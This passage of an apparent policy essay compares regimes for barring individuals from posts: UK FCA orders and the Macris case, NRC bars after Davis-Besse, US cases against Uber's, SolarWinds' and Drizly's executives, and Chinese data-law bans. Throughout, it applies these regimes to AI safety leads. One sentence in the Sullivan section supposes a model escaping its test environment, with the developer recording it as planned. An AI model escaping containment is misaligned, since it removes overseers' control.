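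A bar also appears on the Financial Services Register, the FCA's public list of authorised firms and approved people. By law, the Register must name everyone subject to a prohibition order and describe what the order covers, so an employer can see whether it applies to all regulated work or only to certain posts. The Register records the outcome of a formal process, as does the US list of people excluded from federal health programmes, and does not include customers' unproven complaints, which BrokerCheck does.

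### Achilles Macris and the right to reply

A notice about a firm can damage an employee who has had no chance to respond. Achilles Macris headed the London unit of the Chief Investment Office (CIO) at JPMorgan Chase, the US bank. The unit managed a portfolio of credit trades that lost $6.2 billion in 2012. In September 2013 the bank settled with the FCA and paid £137.6 million. The FCA's notices repeatedly criticised "CIO London management". The FCA was still investigating Macris at the time and had not shown him the notices.

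Under section 393 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, if the reasons in a warning or decision notice identify someone other than its recipient and are prejudicial to them, the FCA generally has to give that person a copy. They can then respond to the warning notice and challenge the decision notice in the Upper Tribunal.

Macris said that people in his market would know who "CIO London management" was. A former manager in his unit and a salesman at another bank testified that they had recognised him. A US Senate committee had named him and described his role in a report published five months before the notices. The Upper Tribunal and the Court of Appeal agreed that the notices identified him.

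The UK Supreme Court reversed that result by four votes to one in *Financial Conduct Authority (Appellant) v Macris (Respondent)* (2017). Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, held that a notice identifies someone only if it uses their name or an equivalent, such as a job title that could apply to just one person. This test allows readers to look up who holds the title, but not to use other facts about the person to work out who is meant.

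His reasons were largely practical. The FCA often resolves a firm's case before those of its employees, and it cannot know what insiders have heard or what is on the internet. If the Senate report had counted towards identifying Macris, the FCA could not have settled with the bank without also giving him a copy of its criticisms, when it might not yet have known the facts about him.

Lord Wilson dissented because he thought this sacrificed too much fairness for efficiency. In the UK Supreme Court's summary of his view, wrongful criticism does most damage within the person's own part of the market. He would have asked whether someone who worked there but did not know Macris personally would recognise him from the notice and readily available public information. Lord Mance also preferred this test, but thought Macris failed it. Lord Neuberger agreed with Lord Sumption, but accepted that the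 case for a wider reading had "considerable force".

A commentary on Mondaq calls the majority's test "undoubtedly narrow". In 2018 the Court of Appeal applied it to Julien Grout, a trader in the same unit, who also lost.

Macris settled his own case in February 2016 with a fine of more than £750,000. The FCA found that he had been party to withholding information from it and had misled it on one occasion. By then his peers had been able to read the criticisms of him for more than two years. The same rule would apply to someone whom the FCA later cleared, and the harm would then be harder to dismiss.

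Under the majority's test, a notice criticising a developer's "head of safety" would give that person a right to reply, but one criticising its "safety leadership" probably would not. People who work on AI safety at one developer may well know who leads that work at another. Lord Wilson's test suits such a small field better, because the readers who could recognise the person are also the ones likely to hire them.

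### The plan to name firms under investigation

In February 2024 the FCA proposed to name firms under investigation whenever it considered this to be in the public interest, after giving them one business day's notice. Until then it had named them only in exceptional circumstances. *Regulator retreat*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the aims were to protect consumers and make enforcement more transparent, and that the industry was almost unanimously opposed.

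The argument for the FCA's plan to name more firms under investigation is that investigations can take years, during which customers continue to deal with a firm the regulator has reason to suspect. Other firms may also correct similar problems sooner if they know what the FCA is investigating. Accountancy Age's *FCA abandons plan to ‘name and shame’ more firms under investigation* (2025) reports critics' concern that early publicity could unfairly damage firms, since many investigations end without enforcement action. Business groups also said the plan could harm the sector at a time of growing regulation, according to Insurance Times (2025).

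As a compromise, the FCA extended the notice period to ten days and agreed to consider the effect on the firm as part of the public interest test. This did not satisfy the industry, and in March 2025 the FCA dropped the new test, citing a "lack of consensus". Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA drops name and shame and D&I proposals* (2025) confirms that the exceptional circumstances test remains.

The FCA kept three milder measures because they had attracted much less concern, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA drops name and shame proposals for regulated firms* (2025). It can confirm an investigation that the firm or another authority has already announced, warn the public about suspected unlawful business outside its regulated sector, and describe the issues it is investigating without naming anyone. Anonymous descriptions could be especially useful in AI safety, because other developers could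 learn that a regulator was investigating, for example, weak tests for dangerous capabilities, and check their own tests.

The objection about firms that turn out to have done nothing wrong is stronger for individuals. A large firm can survive a bad year, but an individual may not find another job in the field. Naming only the firm does not solve this problem, as Macris's case shows, because colleagues and rivals can often guess who is under investigation.

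### The person who resigns first

Someone who expects trouble can leave before any finding exists. In the AI example, the signatory could join the rival while a regulator was still checking the test report, and the rival would have no finding to look up.

In the US, a brokerage firm has to file Form U5 when a broker leaves, whether the broker resigned or was dismissed, and a departure after allegations of certain kinds of misconduct appears on BrokerCheck. FINRA also keeps its authority over brokers for two years after they leave the industry, so resigning does not end an investigation. In the UK, the FCA can bar someone who no longer holds an approved post, and a new employer in finance should learn of the problem from the old firm's regulatory reference. An employer outside regulated finance may hear nothing until the FCA publishes a decision.

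These answers work only if the old employer is honest about why someone left. It may hide the reason to avoid an argument, or exaggerate to punish someone who embarrassed it. Employees cannot correct a false account they haven't seen, and making an account public may end their career before anyone has checked whether it is true.

A confidential record that only the regulator, the next employer and the person concerned could see would reduce both risks. Some people have proposed a FINRA-like body for AI, which could keep such records and continue investigating people after they resign. It could wait to publish a person's name until they had seen the case against them and had a chance to answer it. But the US evidence suggests that some employers would hire the person anyway unless that person were barred.

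## The Davis-Besse engineers: bars in the nuclear industry

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, can bar people from the industry for deliberately giving it false information. It issued orders against five former employees of Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio that was kept running in late 2001 based on inaccurate reports about its reactor. The case is the closest precedent for the AI example because engineers were reporting technical inspection results to a safety regulator while their company tried to avoid a shutdown.

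### What the company told the regulator

Davis-Besse's uranium fuel sits in a steel vessel filled with cooling water that contains boric acid. Control rods enter through 69 nozzles in the vessel's lid, known as the head. The head is 6.5 inches thick and made mostly of carbon steel, which boric acid corrodes if it leaks out. *USA v. David Geisen* (2010), the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on one of the engineers, explains how hard it was to check for leaks. When the reactor shut down for refuelling every two years, staff pushed a camera through small holes around the bottom of the head, but they could not see the very top.

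In 2001 a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its nozzles, which could cause a nozzle to blow out of the head and let coolant escape. In August the NRC asked high-risk plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect every nozzle by the end of the year or show why they could safely wait. Davis-Besse wanted to wait until it refuelled in April 2002. Steven Moffitt, its director of technical services, later testified that the consequences of stopping early would have been "quite severe", mentioning fuel, cost and the effect of a Christmas shutdown on morale.

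The plant's earlier inspections had been poor. The engineer in charge in 1996 estimated that he had seen 50% or 60% of the head. In 2000, deposits kept the camera out of five of the 18 holes, and a consultant who watched the recordings of that year's cleaning saw places where boric acid still filled the gap between the head and the insulation above it. But in its first letter to the NRC, on 4 September 2001, the company stated that this gap "does not impede visual inspection". In a conference call on 3 October, a manager said that staff had inspected the whole head. A slide at a meeting the following week stated that video recordings showed every nozzle to be free of the deposits that would suggest a crack.

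The NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002. The inspection that followed found five cracked nozzles and a cavity the size of a football, where the acid had eaten through all the carbon steel. Only the stainless steel lining was left to hold in the coolant, and the NRC put its thickness at 0.202 to 0.314 inches. The NRC's regional administrator said the agency would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the leakage, according to EHS Today's *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry*.

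### The deliberate misconduct rule

The NRC's power over the engineers came from a regulation, 10 CFR 50.5. It covers employees of companies that hold or apply for a licence, as well as contractors, subcontractors and others who knowingly supply related goods or services. It applies to these people even if they do not hold a licence themselves, as the NRC pointed out when it proposed changes to the rule in 2014.

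The Code of Federal Regulations prohibits these people from engaging in deliberate misconduct that puts the company in breach of the NRC's requirements, or would have done so if undetected. It also prohibits them from deliberately giving the company or the NRC information that they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in some respect that matters to the NRC. A false entry in an internal record can therefore be enough to violate the rule.

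An engineer who misreads an inspection tape and honestly reports the wrong result has not broken this rule, however careless the mistake. The rule therefore does not support a bar for doing the job badly, which was the basis of the case against MoneyGram's compliance chief. Requiring knowledge makes sense in a nuclear plant because safety there depends on people reporting their own errors, and engineers who could lose their careers over an honest mistake might keep quiet about it. But the requirement may also let a manager who signs a document without checking it avoid a bar.

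An order under the rule can bar someone from all NRC-licensed activities, at any company and in any job, which is much broader than a function-specific bar. In its notices about the Davis-Besse managers, the NRC (2006) justified the orders by saying that it lacked "reasonable assurance" that licensed work would comply with its requirements and protect the public if the managers took part. The managers also had to notify the NRC of their first job in the industry after the bar ended.

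### Andrew Siemaszko: the engineer who raised the problem

Andrew Siemaszko became the systems engineer for the reactor's coolant systems in 1999 and led the cleaning of the head in 2000. That year he wrote that the head should be free of deposits so that staff could inspect the nozzles properly. He also placed a formal hold that required action before the reactor could restart. David Geisen, an engineering manager, removed the hold and said staff would clean off all the deposits before the restart, but they did not.

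In April 2005 the NRC issued an order barring Siemaszko for five years. The order relied on two internal documents, a condition report and a work order, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2006). In its letter to him, the NRC (2005) said he had deliberately given incomplete and inaccurate information about the effort to remove the boric acid and the results of that effort. Siemaszko said that he had raised the problem and was being made a scapegoat. ENR's *NRC Proposes Record Fine Against Davis-Besse Plant's Operator* reported that his lawyer, Billie Garde, strongly criticised the NRC's announcement.

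Siemaszko had also helped write the September 2001 letter. His first draft claimed that 95% of the nozzles had been inspected in 2000. A colleague, Prasoon Goyal, questioned the figure because the recordings showed so much boric acid. Siemaszko changed it to a "majority", and when someone asked what that meant, he said 90%.

A jury convicted him on three counts of concealing a material fact and making false statements to the government, according to *Nuclear Regs, False Statements, and Boric Acid Corrosion* (2010). The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in July 2010. The jury had to find him guilty beyond reasonable doubt, but no NRC tribunal ever ruled on the agency's own case, because the NRC put his hearing on hold during the prosecution, despite his objections, and he later settled. The settlement barred him from NRC-regulated work until April 2010. If he took such work after that,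 he had to notify the agency within 20 days and explain why it should trust him to follow the rules.

The order did not take effect immediately, so in theory Siemaszko could have worked in the industry while he waited for his hearing. But an unresolved accusation may have much the same effect as a bar. An official quoted by the NRC said the agency's investigations and enforcement actions would have kept him out of the industry for almost eight years.

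Siemaszko was right that he had raised the problem. The hold he placed on the reactor is strong evidence, since he would have had little reason to place it if he had wanted to hide the deposits. But after Geisen overruled him, he helped to give the regulator a reassuring account. Someone can report a danger honestly and still be dishonest about it after the company decides to carry on. The better argument that he was a scapegoat is that the NRC sought the same five-year bar for him as for the manager who had removed his hold.

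### David Geisen: convicted by a jury, cleared by a licensing board

David Geisen was the plant's manager of design engineering. In June 2001 he approved a memo acknowledging that leaks had significantly impeded the last inspection. He signed off the September letter for himself and for Moffitt, his supervisor. In October he told the NRC that staff had inspected the whole head. Moffitt testified that Geisen later decided this was true only of the 1996 inspection and set out to correct it in further letters. The engineer who led the 1996 inspection had estimated that he saw little more than half of the head.

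In January 2006, the NRC barred Geisen for five years. A worksheet from the NRC panel that proposed the bar lists two reasons for its length: the significance of what happened at Davis-Besse, and the five years already imposed on another former employee for equally significant misconduct. Unlike Siemaszko's order, Geisen's took effect immediately, and he lost his job because of it at another nuclear plant, where he had worked for three years.

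Five bodies then considered much the same conduct, and they did not agree.

| Who decided | What they had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NRC staff, 2006 | Was there adequate evidence, similar to probable cause, for an immediate bar? | Barred him |
| Jury | Was he guilty beyond reasonable doubt? | Convicted him on three counts |
| Licensing board, 2009 | Was it more likely than not that he knew the statements were false? | Set the bar aside, 2–1 |
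| Sixth Circuit, July 2010 | Was there enough evidence for the convictions, and was the trial fair? | Upheld the convictions |
| NRC commissioners, August 2010 | Did the evidence support the board's findings? | Upheld the board |

Geisen lost under the strictest standard of proof but won under a more lenient one, perhaps because the jury could convict him on a broader idea of knowledge. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2010) defends an instruction about "deliberate ignorance", which let the jury treat Geisen as knowing the information was false if he was aware of a high probability that it was and deliberately avoided finding out. The Sixth Circuit approved the instruction, although one of the three judges dissented in part, and the Supreme Court declined Geisen's request for review.

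The licensing board, a panel of three administrative judges that hears challenges to NRC orders, needed evidence of what he actually knew. NRC staff argued in a 2009 filing that the jury's verdict should settle the question. The board disagreed, because the jury might have convicted him for deliberate ignorance, which the NRC's rule did not cover.

Geisen admitted before the hearing that some of his statements had been false, so the five days of evidence were mainly about his state of mind. His lawyers argued that receiving copies of Goyal's emails over the course of a year did not prove that he remembered them when he signed the letter. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011) summarises the Board's split decision. The majority found an "abundance of circumstantial evidence" against him, but not enough to show that he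 more likely than not knew the statements were false. It gave no weight to an interview record that had seemed to show he knew, because the record conflicted with the other evidence about what he was doing in August 2001. Judge Roy Hawkens dissented and would have upheld the charge, because Geisen conceded that he had read, closely reviewed, discussed or approved many documents describing the true state of affairs.

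The commissioners found the case close and said the outcome "plausibly could have been different". The trial judge had also called the criminal case close. Reasonable people considered Geisen's state of mind at length and reached opposite conclusions. Because both cases were close, neither result is good evidence that the other was wrong.

### Who bears the cost of a close case

The bar took effect immediately, so it had already harmed Geisen for more than three and a half years when the board set it aside in August 2009. In July 2006 the NRC (2006) accepted that delaying his hearing would harm him more than going ahead would harm the prosecutors. It later postponed the hearing anyway to avoid conflicts with the criminal case, and the hearing began in December 2008.

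An immediate bar makes sense if someone might soon cause an accident. It is harder to justify more than four years after the events, when the person has been working elsewhere and the agency has finished a long investigation. Even Hawkens, who thought Geisen had known, observed that staff had had "ample time" to offer him some kind of hearing before barring him.

Geisen claimed more than $250,000 in legal fees after he won. The board refused the claim because the law on such awards did not cover this type of hearing and because the staff's case had been reasonable. His former employer had agreed to pay for his defence unless it found that he had committed deliberate misconduct, and it had concluded that he had not. An engineer without this support might have settled, whether or not they were guilty. An AI developer could likewise choose whose defence to pay for, which would give it some influence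 over which employees contested the regulator's findings and what they said about their managers.

After the case, the commissioners ordered a review of how the agency's enforcement and criminal prosecutions affect each other (Vietti-Cook, 2010, *Staff Requirements*). In 2014 the NRC proposed adding deliberate ignorance to the misconduct rule, but the current text still requires knowledge. In a later case about a manager accused of retaliating against an employee, a licensing board again required actual knowledge and rejected the argument that it was enough that a reasonable person should have known, according to Conner & Winters' *Nuclear Employer Alert*.

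### Penalties for the company and its managers

The NRC also barred Moffitt and Dale Miller, the plant's compliance supervisor, for five years each, and Goyal for one year. Goyal had recommended access doors in 1996 so that staff could see more of the head, but the plant never installed them. He had also repeatedly urged his colleagues to make cleaning a priority. He testified that he was uncomfortable signing off the September letter because it exaggerated how thorough the inspections had been, but he signed it. Goyal and three other employees avoided trial by signing deferred prosecution agreements, but Geisen rejected one.

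FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran the plant, faced an NRC fine of $5.45 million, then a record. It also agreed to pay $28 million to resolve the criminal case against it. The company kept its licence. In response to a petition about the plant, the NRC said it would revoke the licence if new information showed that revocation was the appropriate sanction.

None of the five barred employees ranked above director. Geisen told an investigator that the site vice-president was very upset when the NRC called in September 2001 to suggest an earlier shutdown, and managers then became more involved in the negotiations. This does not show that the vice-president knew the reports were false, but it does show a weakness of a rule that depends on what people knew. The engineers who watched the tapes and wrote the letters left the most evidence of what they knew, while executives who pressed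 for a result could truthfully say they had relied on the engineers.

The UK's reasonable steps standard, or the drug law under which the Purdue executives pleaded guilty, would have made it easier to hold the people who set the schedule responsible. But the drug law might also have punished executives whose staff had deceived them.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, an NRC task force found that the regulator itself had failed to put together the information it already had about safety at Davis-Besse. The task force made 51 recommendations, several about the NRC's own inspections, training and licensing. Penalties for individual engineers could not have fixed these problems, although the problems do not excuse false reports.

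### How the NRC publishes its actions

The NRC names the people it acts against on a public web page. According to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals*, notices of violation normally stay there for one year and orders stay until the restriction ends. Each entry gives the type of action, the date and a short description. An employer can therefore check whether a candidate is currently barred without seeing every old case.

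The agency does not always keep to these periods. A three-year bar from November 2012 was still on the page in July 2025, almost ten years after it should have ended. The orders, which name the people barred, also stay permanently in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Anyone can still read the NRC (2006) order against Geisen, which contains the accusations but not the later decision to set it aside. A register of barred safety leads should at least link each order to the outcome of any appeal.

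### From reactor inspections to model tests

Much of the dispute at Davis-Besse was about how to describe incomplete evidence. The inspectors had seen some nozzles clearly, some poorly and some not at all, and the company had to tell the regulator how much confidence this justified. A safety lead faces a similar problem when testers have checked a model for dangerous capabilities with too little time or only partial access. "We found no evidence of the capability" could be true and still mislead a regulator who does not know how little the testers looked. Siemaszko's changing percentages show how a technical estimate can turn into a negotiation over wording, and Goyal's bar shows that private misgivings may not protect someone who signs the result.

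A case against a safety lead would probably be harder to prove. The NRC had specified that a proper inspection must cover all the nozzles, with no deposits in the way, and investigators could compare the company's claims with video recordings. No comparably settled standard exists for how hard testers must try to draw out a dangerous capability, so experts could disagree about whether a report was false, even before considering what the signatory knew. The cavity was also found within months, whereas a capability that testers missed might stay hidden for years.

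The NRC's bars are also easy to enforce. Nobody can run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence, so a barred engineer cannot avoid the order by joining a rival company. AI developers don't generally need a licence to train or release a model, so a law would have to define the barred work another way, perhaps as preparing or approving the safety reports that developers must give to a regulator. A rule like the NRC's would also need agreed standards for testing models, because without them it would catch only the most obvious lies.

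## Security and data-protection chiefs in the United States and China

US technology companies, including AI developers, generally need no licence, and neither do their heads of security. If a security chief misleads the government, the authorities have to rely on criminal law, securities law or a negotiated settlement. China's data-protection and cybersecurity laws, by contrast, provide for barring individuals from certain posts.

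### Joe Sullivan and the second breach at Uber

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating a 2014 breach in which a hacker found a login key in publicly posted code and downloaded sensitive information about tens of thousands of drivers. According to the federal appeals ruling in his case, the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), Sullivan gave FTC staff a presentation on Uber's security, testified about its use of encryption and supervised at least two of the company's official statements to the agency.

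In October 2016 hackers got in again in much the same way and downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of some 600,000 people. Sullivan and his colleagues tracked the hackers down and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers for reporting weaknesses. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research.

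Sullivan falsely told other employees that he had informed Uber's general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that the company encrypted its stored data. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, as reported in The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in March 2025, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June shows that the justices declined to hear his case.

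Sullivan argued on appeal that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything, and that the jury might have convicted him merely for staying silent. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a conviction required such a duty. Uber had one, and the judges were sure the jury had found that he deliberately caused Uber to break it. A safety lead who hid a test result from an investigation could be guilty on the same reasoning, even if the law required only the developer to report. But this offence applies only if an official proceeding is already under way and the person knows about it.

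Sullivan also argued that the agreement with the hackers had made their access lawful. The court held that Uber could not authorise the hack after it had happened. An AI developer might be similarly tempted to record a model's escape from its test environment as a planned exercise.

The convictions did not bar Sullivan from working in security. The internet company Cloudflare hired him as its chief security officer in 2018, when the cover-up and his dismissal were already public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Settles 2016 Hacking Case With DoJ* reports that he kept the job after prosecutors charged him in August 2020, and took leave only to prepare for his trial. His case is close to the AI example. Nobody outside Cloudflare had to consider whether he was fit for the job, though this doesn't show that he was bad at it.

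Uber avoided prosecution by agreeing to provide evidence and witnesses against Sullivan. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive in 2016, faced no charges, although Sullivan had told him about the agreement with the hackers. If Sullivan had worked in UK finance, the regulator could have sought to bar him without waiting for a criminal trial, and Jes Staley's case suggests that misleading the regulator would have been enough reason to do so.

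### Tim Brown and the bar the SEC gave up

In 2020 it emerged that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. Many customers had installed the updates, including US government agencies. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Tim Brown, in October 2023. The law firm Alston & Bird describes the case as the SEC's first formal action against a chief information security officer. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds had told the public its security was much better than Brown knew it to be, and it asked the court to fine him and bar him from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

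A court can impose this kind of bar on someone who has committed securities fraud if their conduct shows they are unfit to serve. It is a kind of fitness test, but for running a public company rather than for security work. Brown could still have run security at a private company, and perhaps at a public one if the post did not legally make him an officer. An officer bar would be an equally poor way to keep a safety lead out of safety work.

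In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the case. He rejected the claims about what SolarWinds told investors after the attack and an unusual argument that weak cybersecurity broke the rules on internal accounting controls. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) describes what remained as a "narrow slice" of the fraud claims. Those claims concerned a statement on the company's website about its security practices, such as its password rules.

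The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement, but in November the SEC dropped the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the dismissal to "the exercise of its discretion" and does not address whether the remaining claims were right. The law firm Freshfields found the reversal striking because the SEC had indicated that it would go to trial, even under the new administration. Freshfields also thought it highly unusual that the SEC's new enforcement director signed the filing herself. SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to seek their legal fees.

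Brown was publicly accused of fraud for two years, but no court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent, so the outcome is weak evidence for or against him. The claim that survived could still matter to AI developers, because a frontier AI framework is also a public description of a company's precautions. If investors rely on the framework, a safety lead who knows it is false might face a similar claim.

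### The order that follows James Rellas

The FTC brought a case against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a 2020 breach exposed the personal information of about 2.5 million customers. The FTC alleged that the company had known about security problems for two years, and that Rellas had hired senior executives for functions such as finance and marketing but none to run security. He and the company settled, and the FTC finalised its order against them in January 2023.

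The order lets Rellas work anywhere. But according to the FTC, he must set up a security programme at any business he moves to that collects information from more than 25,000 people, if he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for information security. These restrictions last ten years, according to JD Supra. The FTC said in 2022 that the order should follow him because executives often change companies "notwithstanding blemishes on their track record". Uber, which had bought Drizly in 2021, shut it down in 2024, so an order against the company alone would now do very little.

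Christine Wilson, an FTC commissioner, supported the action against Drizly but objected to naming Rellas. She argued that chief executives have to choose which risks deserve their attention, and that the FTC should not replace their judgement about priorities with its own. Her objection has some force, since a chief executive cannot personally oversee everything, but it is weaker because Drizly had received a warning.

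A duty that travels with someone costs them much less than a bar, so it can be justified on weaker evidence. Take the earlier comparison between the cost of wrongly barring a fit person (C) and the cost of wrongly admitting an unfit one (H), and suppose again that H is four times C. Suppose also that the duty costs a fit person a tenth as much as a bar would, and prevents half of the harm that an unfit person would do. If the probability that the person is unfit is p, the expected costs are:

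- no action: 4C × p
- travelling duty: 2C × p + 0.1C × (1 − p)
- bar: C × (1 − p)

With these invented numbers, doing nothing is best when p is below about 5%, the duty is best between about 5% and 31%, and a bar is best above that. In the middle range, a regulator that could only choose between a bar and no action would do worse than one that could also impose the duty.

Assuming that the duty prevents half the harm would be reasonable for someone like Rellas, whose alleged failing was neglect, but far too optimistic for someone like Sullivan, because a security programme depends on honest reporting. In the AI example, an order might require any developer that hired the signatory to have an outside body repeat the dangerous-capability tests. This could work well if the signatory had misunderstood the original test, but less well if they had lied and could choose what the outside body saw.

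The order also assumes that Rellas has enough power to carry it out. A chief executive can create a security programme, but a safety lead may not control the budget for one. A duty that followed safety leads to new jobs would probably have to bind the new employer as well, perhaps as a condition of the appointment. Some employers would then decide not to hire the person, so in practice the duty would become a mild bar to being hired.

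### What security chiefs say has changed

Sivesind (2025) wrote in *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC* that the end of the case sent a "wave of relief" through corporate security offices. SolarWinds hoped the dismissal would ease security chiefs' fears about doing their jobs.

Surveys from before the dismissal suggest that these fears were common. In a 2024 survey paid for by BlackFog, which sells protection against ransomware, 70% of respondents said stories about security chiefs' personal liability had worsened their opinion of the role. About four in ten thought the trend had made boards take security more seriously, but only about one in ten reported a bigger budget as a result. In a 2024 survey by Proofpoint, another security company, about two thirds of chief information security officers were concerned about personal liability. Around seven in ten would not join an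 organisation unless it offered them directors' and officers' insurance, which pays senior people's legal costs if they are sued over their work.

Both companies sell products to the people they surveyed and benefit from publicity about how difficult the job is. Like the surveys of compliance officers, theirs measure opinions and intentions rather than resignations. The demand for insurance is the most believable result because insurance costs an employer money and a candidate can ask for it.

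Insurance and indemnities give security chiefs only partial protection, and neither can restore a career after a bar. Security chiefs often have "officer" in their job titles without being officers in the legal sense, so an insurance policy might not cover them unless the company adds them by name. A company can also promise to pay an employee's legal costs (an indemnity), but SEC settlements normally forbid people from having their fines reimbursed.

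The Sullivan and Brown cases carry different lessons, although security chiefs tend to discuss them together. Sullivan could have avoided prosecution by telling the FTC about the breach. It is less obvious what Brown should have done about a statement on a website. Following the usual advice to record every concern in writing might not have helped him, because the SEC used internal warnings about weak security as evidence that the public statement was false. A company protects its experts better by correcting its public statements when those experts find problems than by adopting any policy.

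### Two bans in Chinese law

The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires an organisation that processes more than a set amount of personal information to appoint an officer whom regulators can hold responsible. Under Article 52, the officer supervises how the organisation handles and protects the data, and the organisation must give regulators the officer's name. Since July 2025, organisations have had to report these officers through an online system, according to the National Law Review's *China Initiates Mandatory Reporting Regime for Personal Information Protection Officers* (2025). The organisation chooses the officer, and reporting the name is not a request for approval.

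Article 66 of the same law contains the bar, which applies when an organisation has broken the law or failed in its duties to protect personal information, and the circumstances are "grave". A regulator at provincial level or above can then fine the people directly responsible between 100,000 and 1 million yuan (about $15,000 to $147,000) and prohibit them for a period from serving as directors, supervisors, senior managers or personal information protection officers of "relevant enterprises". The article does not define "grave" or "relevant enterprises", or set a maximum length for the bar.

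The Cybersecurity Law has a separate ban, which by coincidence is also in Article 66 of the current text. China amended this law in October 2025, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, gives the triggers in full. The ban applies to people who break Article 29, which prohibits:

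- hacking into networks, disrupting them or stealing data from them
- supplying programs or tools made for such attacks
- knowingly helping attackers, for example with technical support, advertising or payments

If the police impose an administrative penalty for one of these acts, such as a few days' detention, the person may not work in cybersecurity management or key network operation posts for five years. If a court imposes a criminal penalty, the ban lasts for life.

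| | Data protection law | Cybersecurity Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can face a bar | People directly responsible for a grave breach | People who carry out or assist attacks |
| Is it automatic? | No, the regulator decides | Yes, after a police or criminal penalty |
| Which posts it closes | Director, supervisor, senior manager, data protection officer | Cybersecurity management and key network operation |
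| How long it lasts | A period the regulator sets | Five years or life |

The Cybersecurity Law's ban is both a statutory disqualification and a function-specific bar, but it does not apply to security chiefs who merely do their jobs badly. If a network operator neglects its security duties and causes harm or refuses to correct the problem, the people directly responsible pay a fine. The amendment raised the maximum personal fine to 1 million yuan, for incidents with exceptionally severe consequences, such as a critical system losing its main functions. Someone like Thomas Haider, whose failing was neglect, would therefore keep the right to do the same work under this law but could lose it under the data protection law.

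According to the CSET translation of the law, China also requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport networks, to run security background checks on people before appointing them to manage security or fill other key positions. The law does not list what would make a candidate unsuitable.

There appears to be no widely known case of a regulator using the data protection ban. The Cybersecurity Law's bans are probably more common because they follow automatically from other penalties, but there seems to be no public count of them. A ban may also have little effect if no employer checks for it.

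### The Didi fines

The best-known personal penalties came in July 2022, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, fined two executives of the ride-hailing company Didi 1 million yuan each. The CAC found that Didi had illegally collected data, including screenshots from users' phones and facial recognition data on passengers, and held Cheng Wei, the chairman and chief executive, and Jean Liu, the president, responsible. It fined the company 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion at the time.

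This was the maximum personal fine for a grave breach of the data protection law, but the CAC did not announce a bar on either of them, and they kept their jobs. If neither faced a bar after a case this large, it is unclear what would lead to one. The regulator did not explain its decision. It may have thought that removing the founder would damage a company that millions of drivers depended on, or it may have seen the fines as a sufficient warning to other executives.

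Many observers suspected from the timing that the case was about more than privacy. Didi sold shares in New York in the summer of 2021, reportedly despite regulators' reservations, and the CAC opened its investigation days later. It announced the fines a few weeks after Didi left the exchange. It also accused Didi of processing data in ways that seriously affected national security, but gave no details. The privacy violations may well have been real, but outsiders cannot tell how much they contributed to the penalty.

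### Notice, appeal, publication and political use

On paper, China gives people reasonable protection before it restricts their employment. The Administrative Penalty Law requires an agency to tell them what it proposes and why, consider their response and offer a hearing. They can then ask for an official review or go to court. David Geisen had fewer rights at first, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission barred him before any hearing.

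These rights offer less protection if the reviewer is not independent. China's courts operate under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the CAC is also a Party office under another name. NPC Observer lists that office as one of the two main drafters of the amended Cybersecurity Law. An executive who challenged a CAC decision would therefore be asking one Party-led body to overrule another. The five-year cybersecurity ban is even harsher in one respect, because a police decision can trigger it without a trial.

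Americans get stronger hearings, but the process can take years. Sullivan's case lasted almost six years from the first charges to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear his appeal. He had a jury, a high standard of proof and an appeals court that answered his arguments in detail. Rellas avoided a long case by settling, so no judge examined whether he had been at fault.

The two countries also differ in what the public learns. US agencies and prosecutors usually name individuals when they bring a case, so Brown's reputation suffered before a judge had ruled, but outsiders could read the complaint and see why most of it failed. Chinese agencies must publish penalty decisions that have "a certain social impact", which leaves them much discretion. In the Didi case, the CAC kept the national security findings secret. Neither Chinese law creates a register of barred people like the one in UK finance.

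The risk of political use is greater in China, where the regulator answers to the ruling party and the data protection bar does not define its main terms, but it also exists in the US. The SEC pursued Brown under one administration and dropped the case under the next, without a ruling on the remaining claim. If enforcement can stop for reasons unrelated to the evidence, it could also start for such reasons. Narrow triggers offer some protection. The Cybersecurity Law's ban protects better than the data protection bar because Article 29 at least describes what the person must have done.

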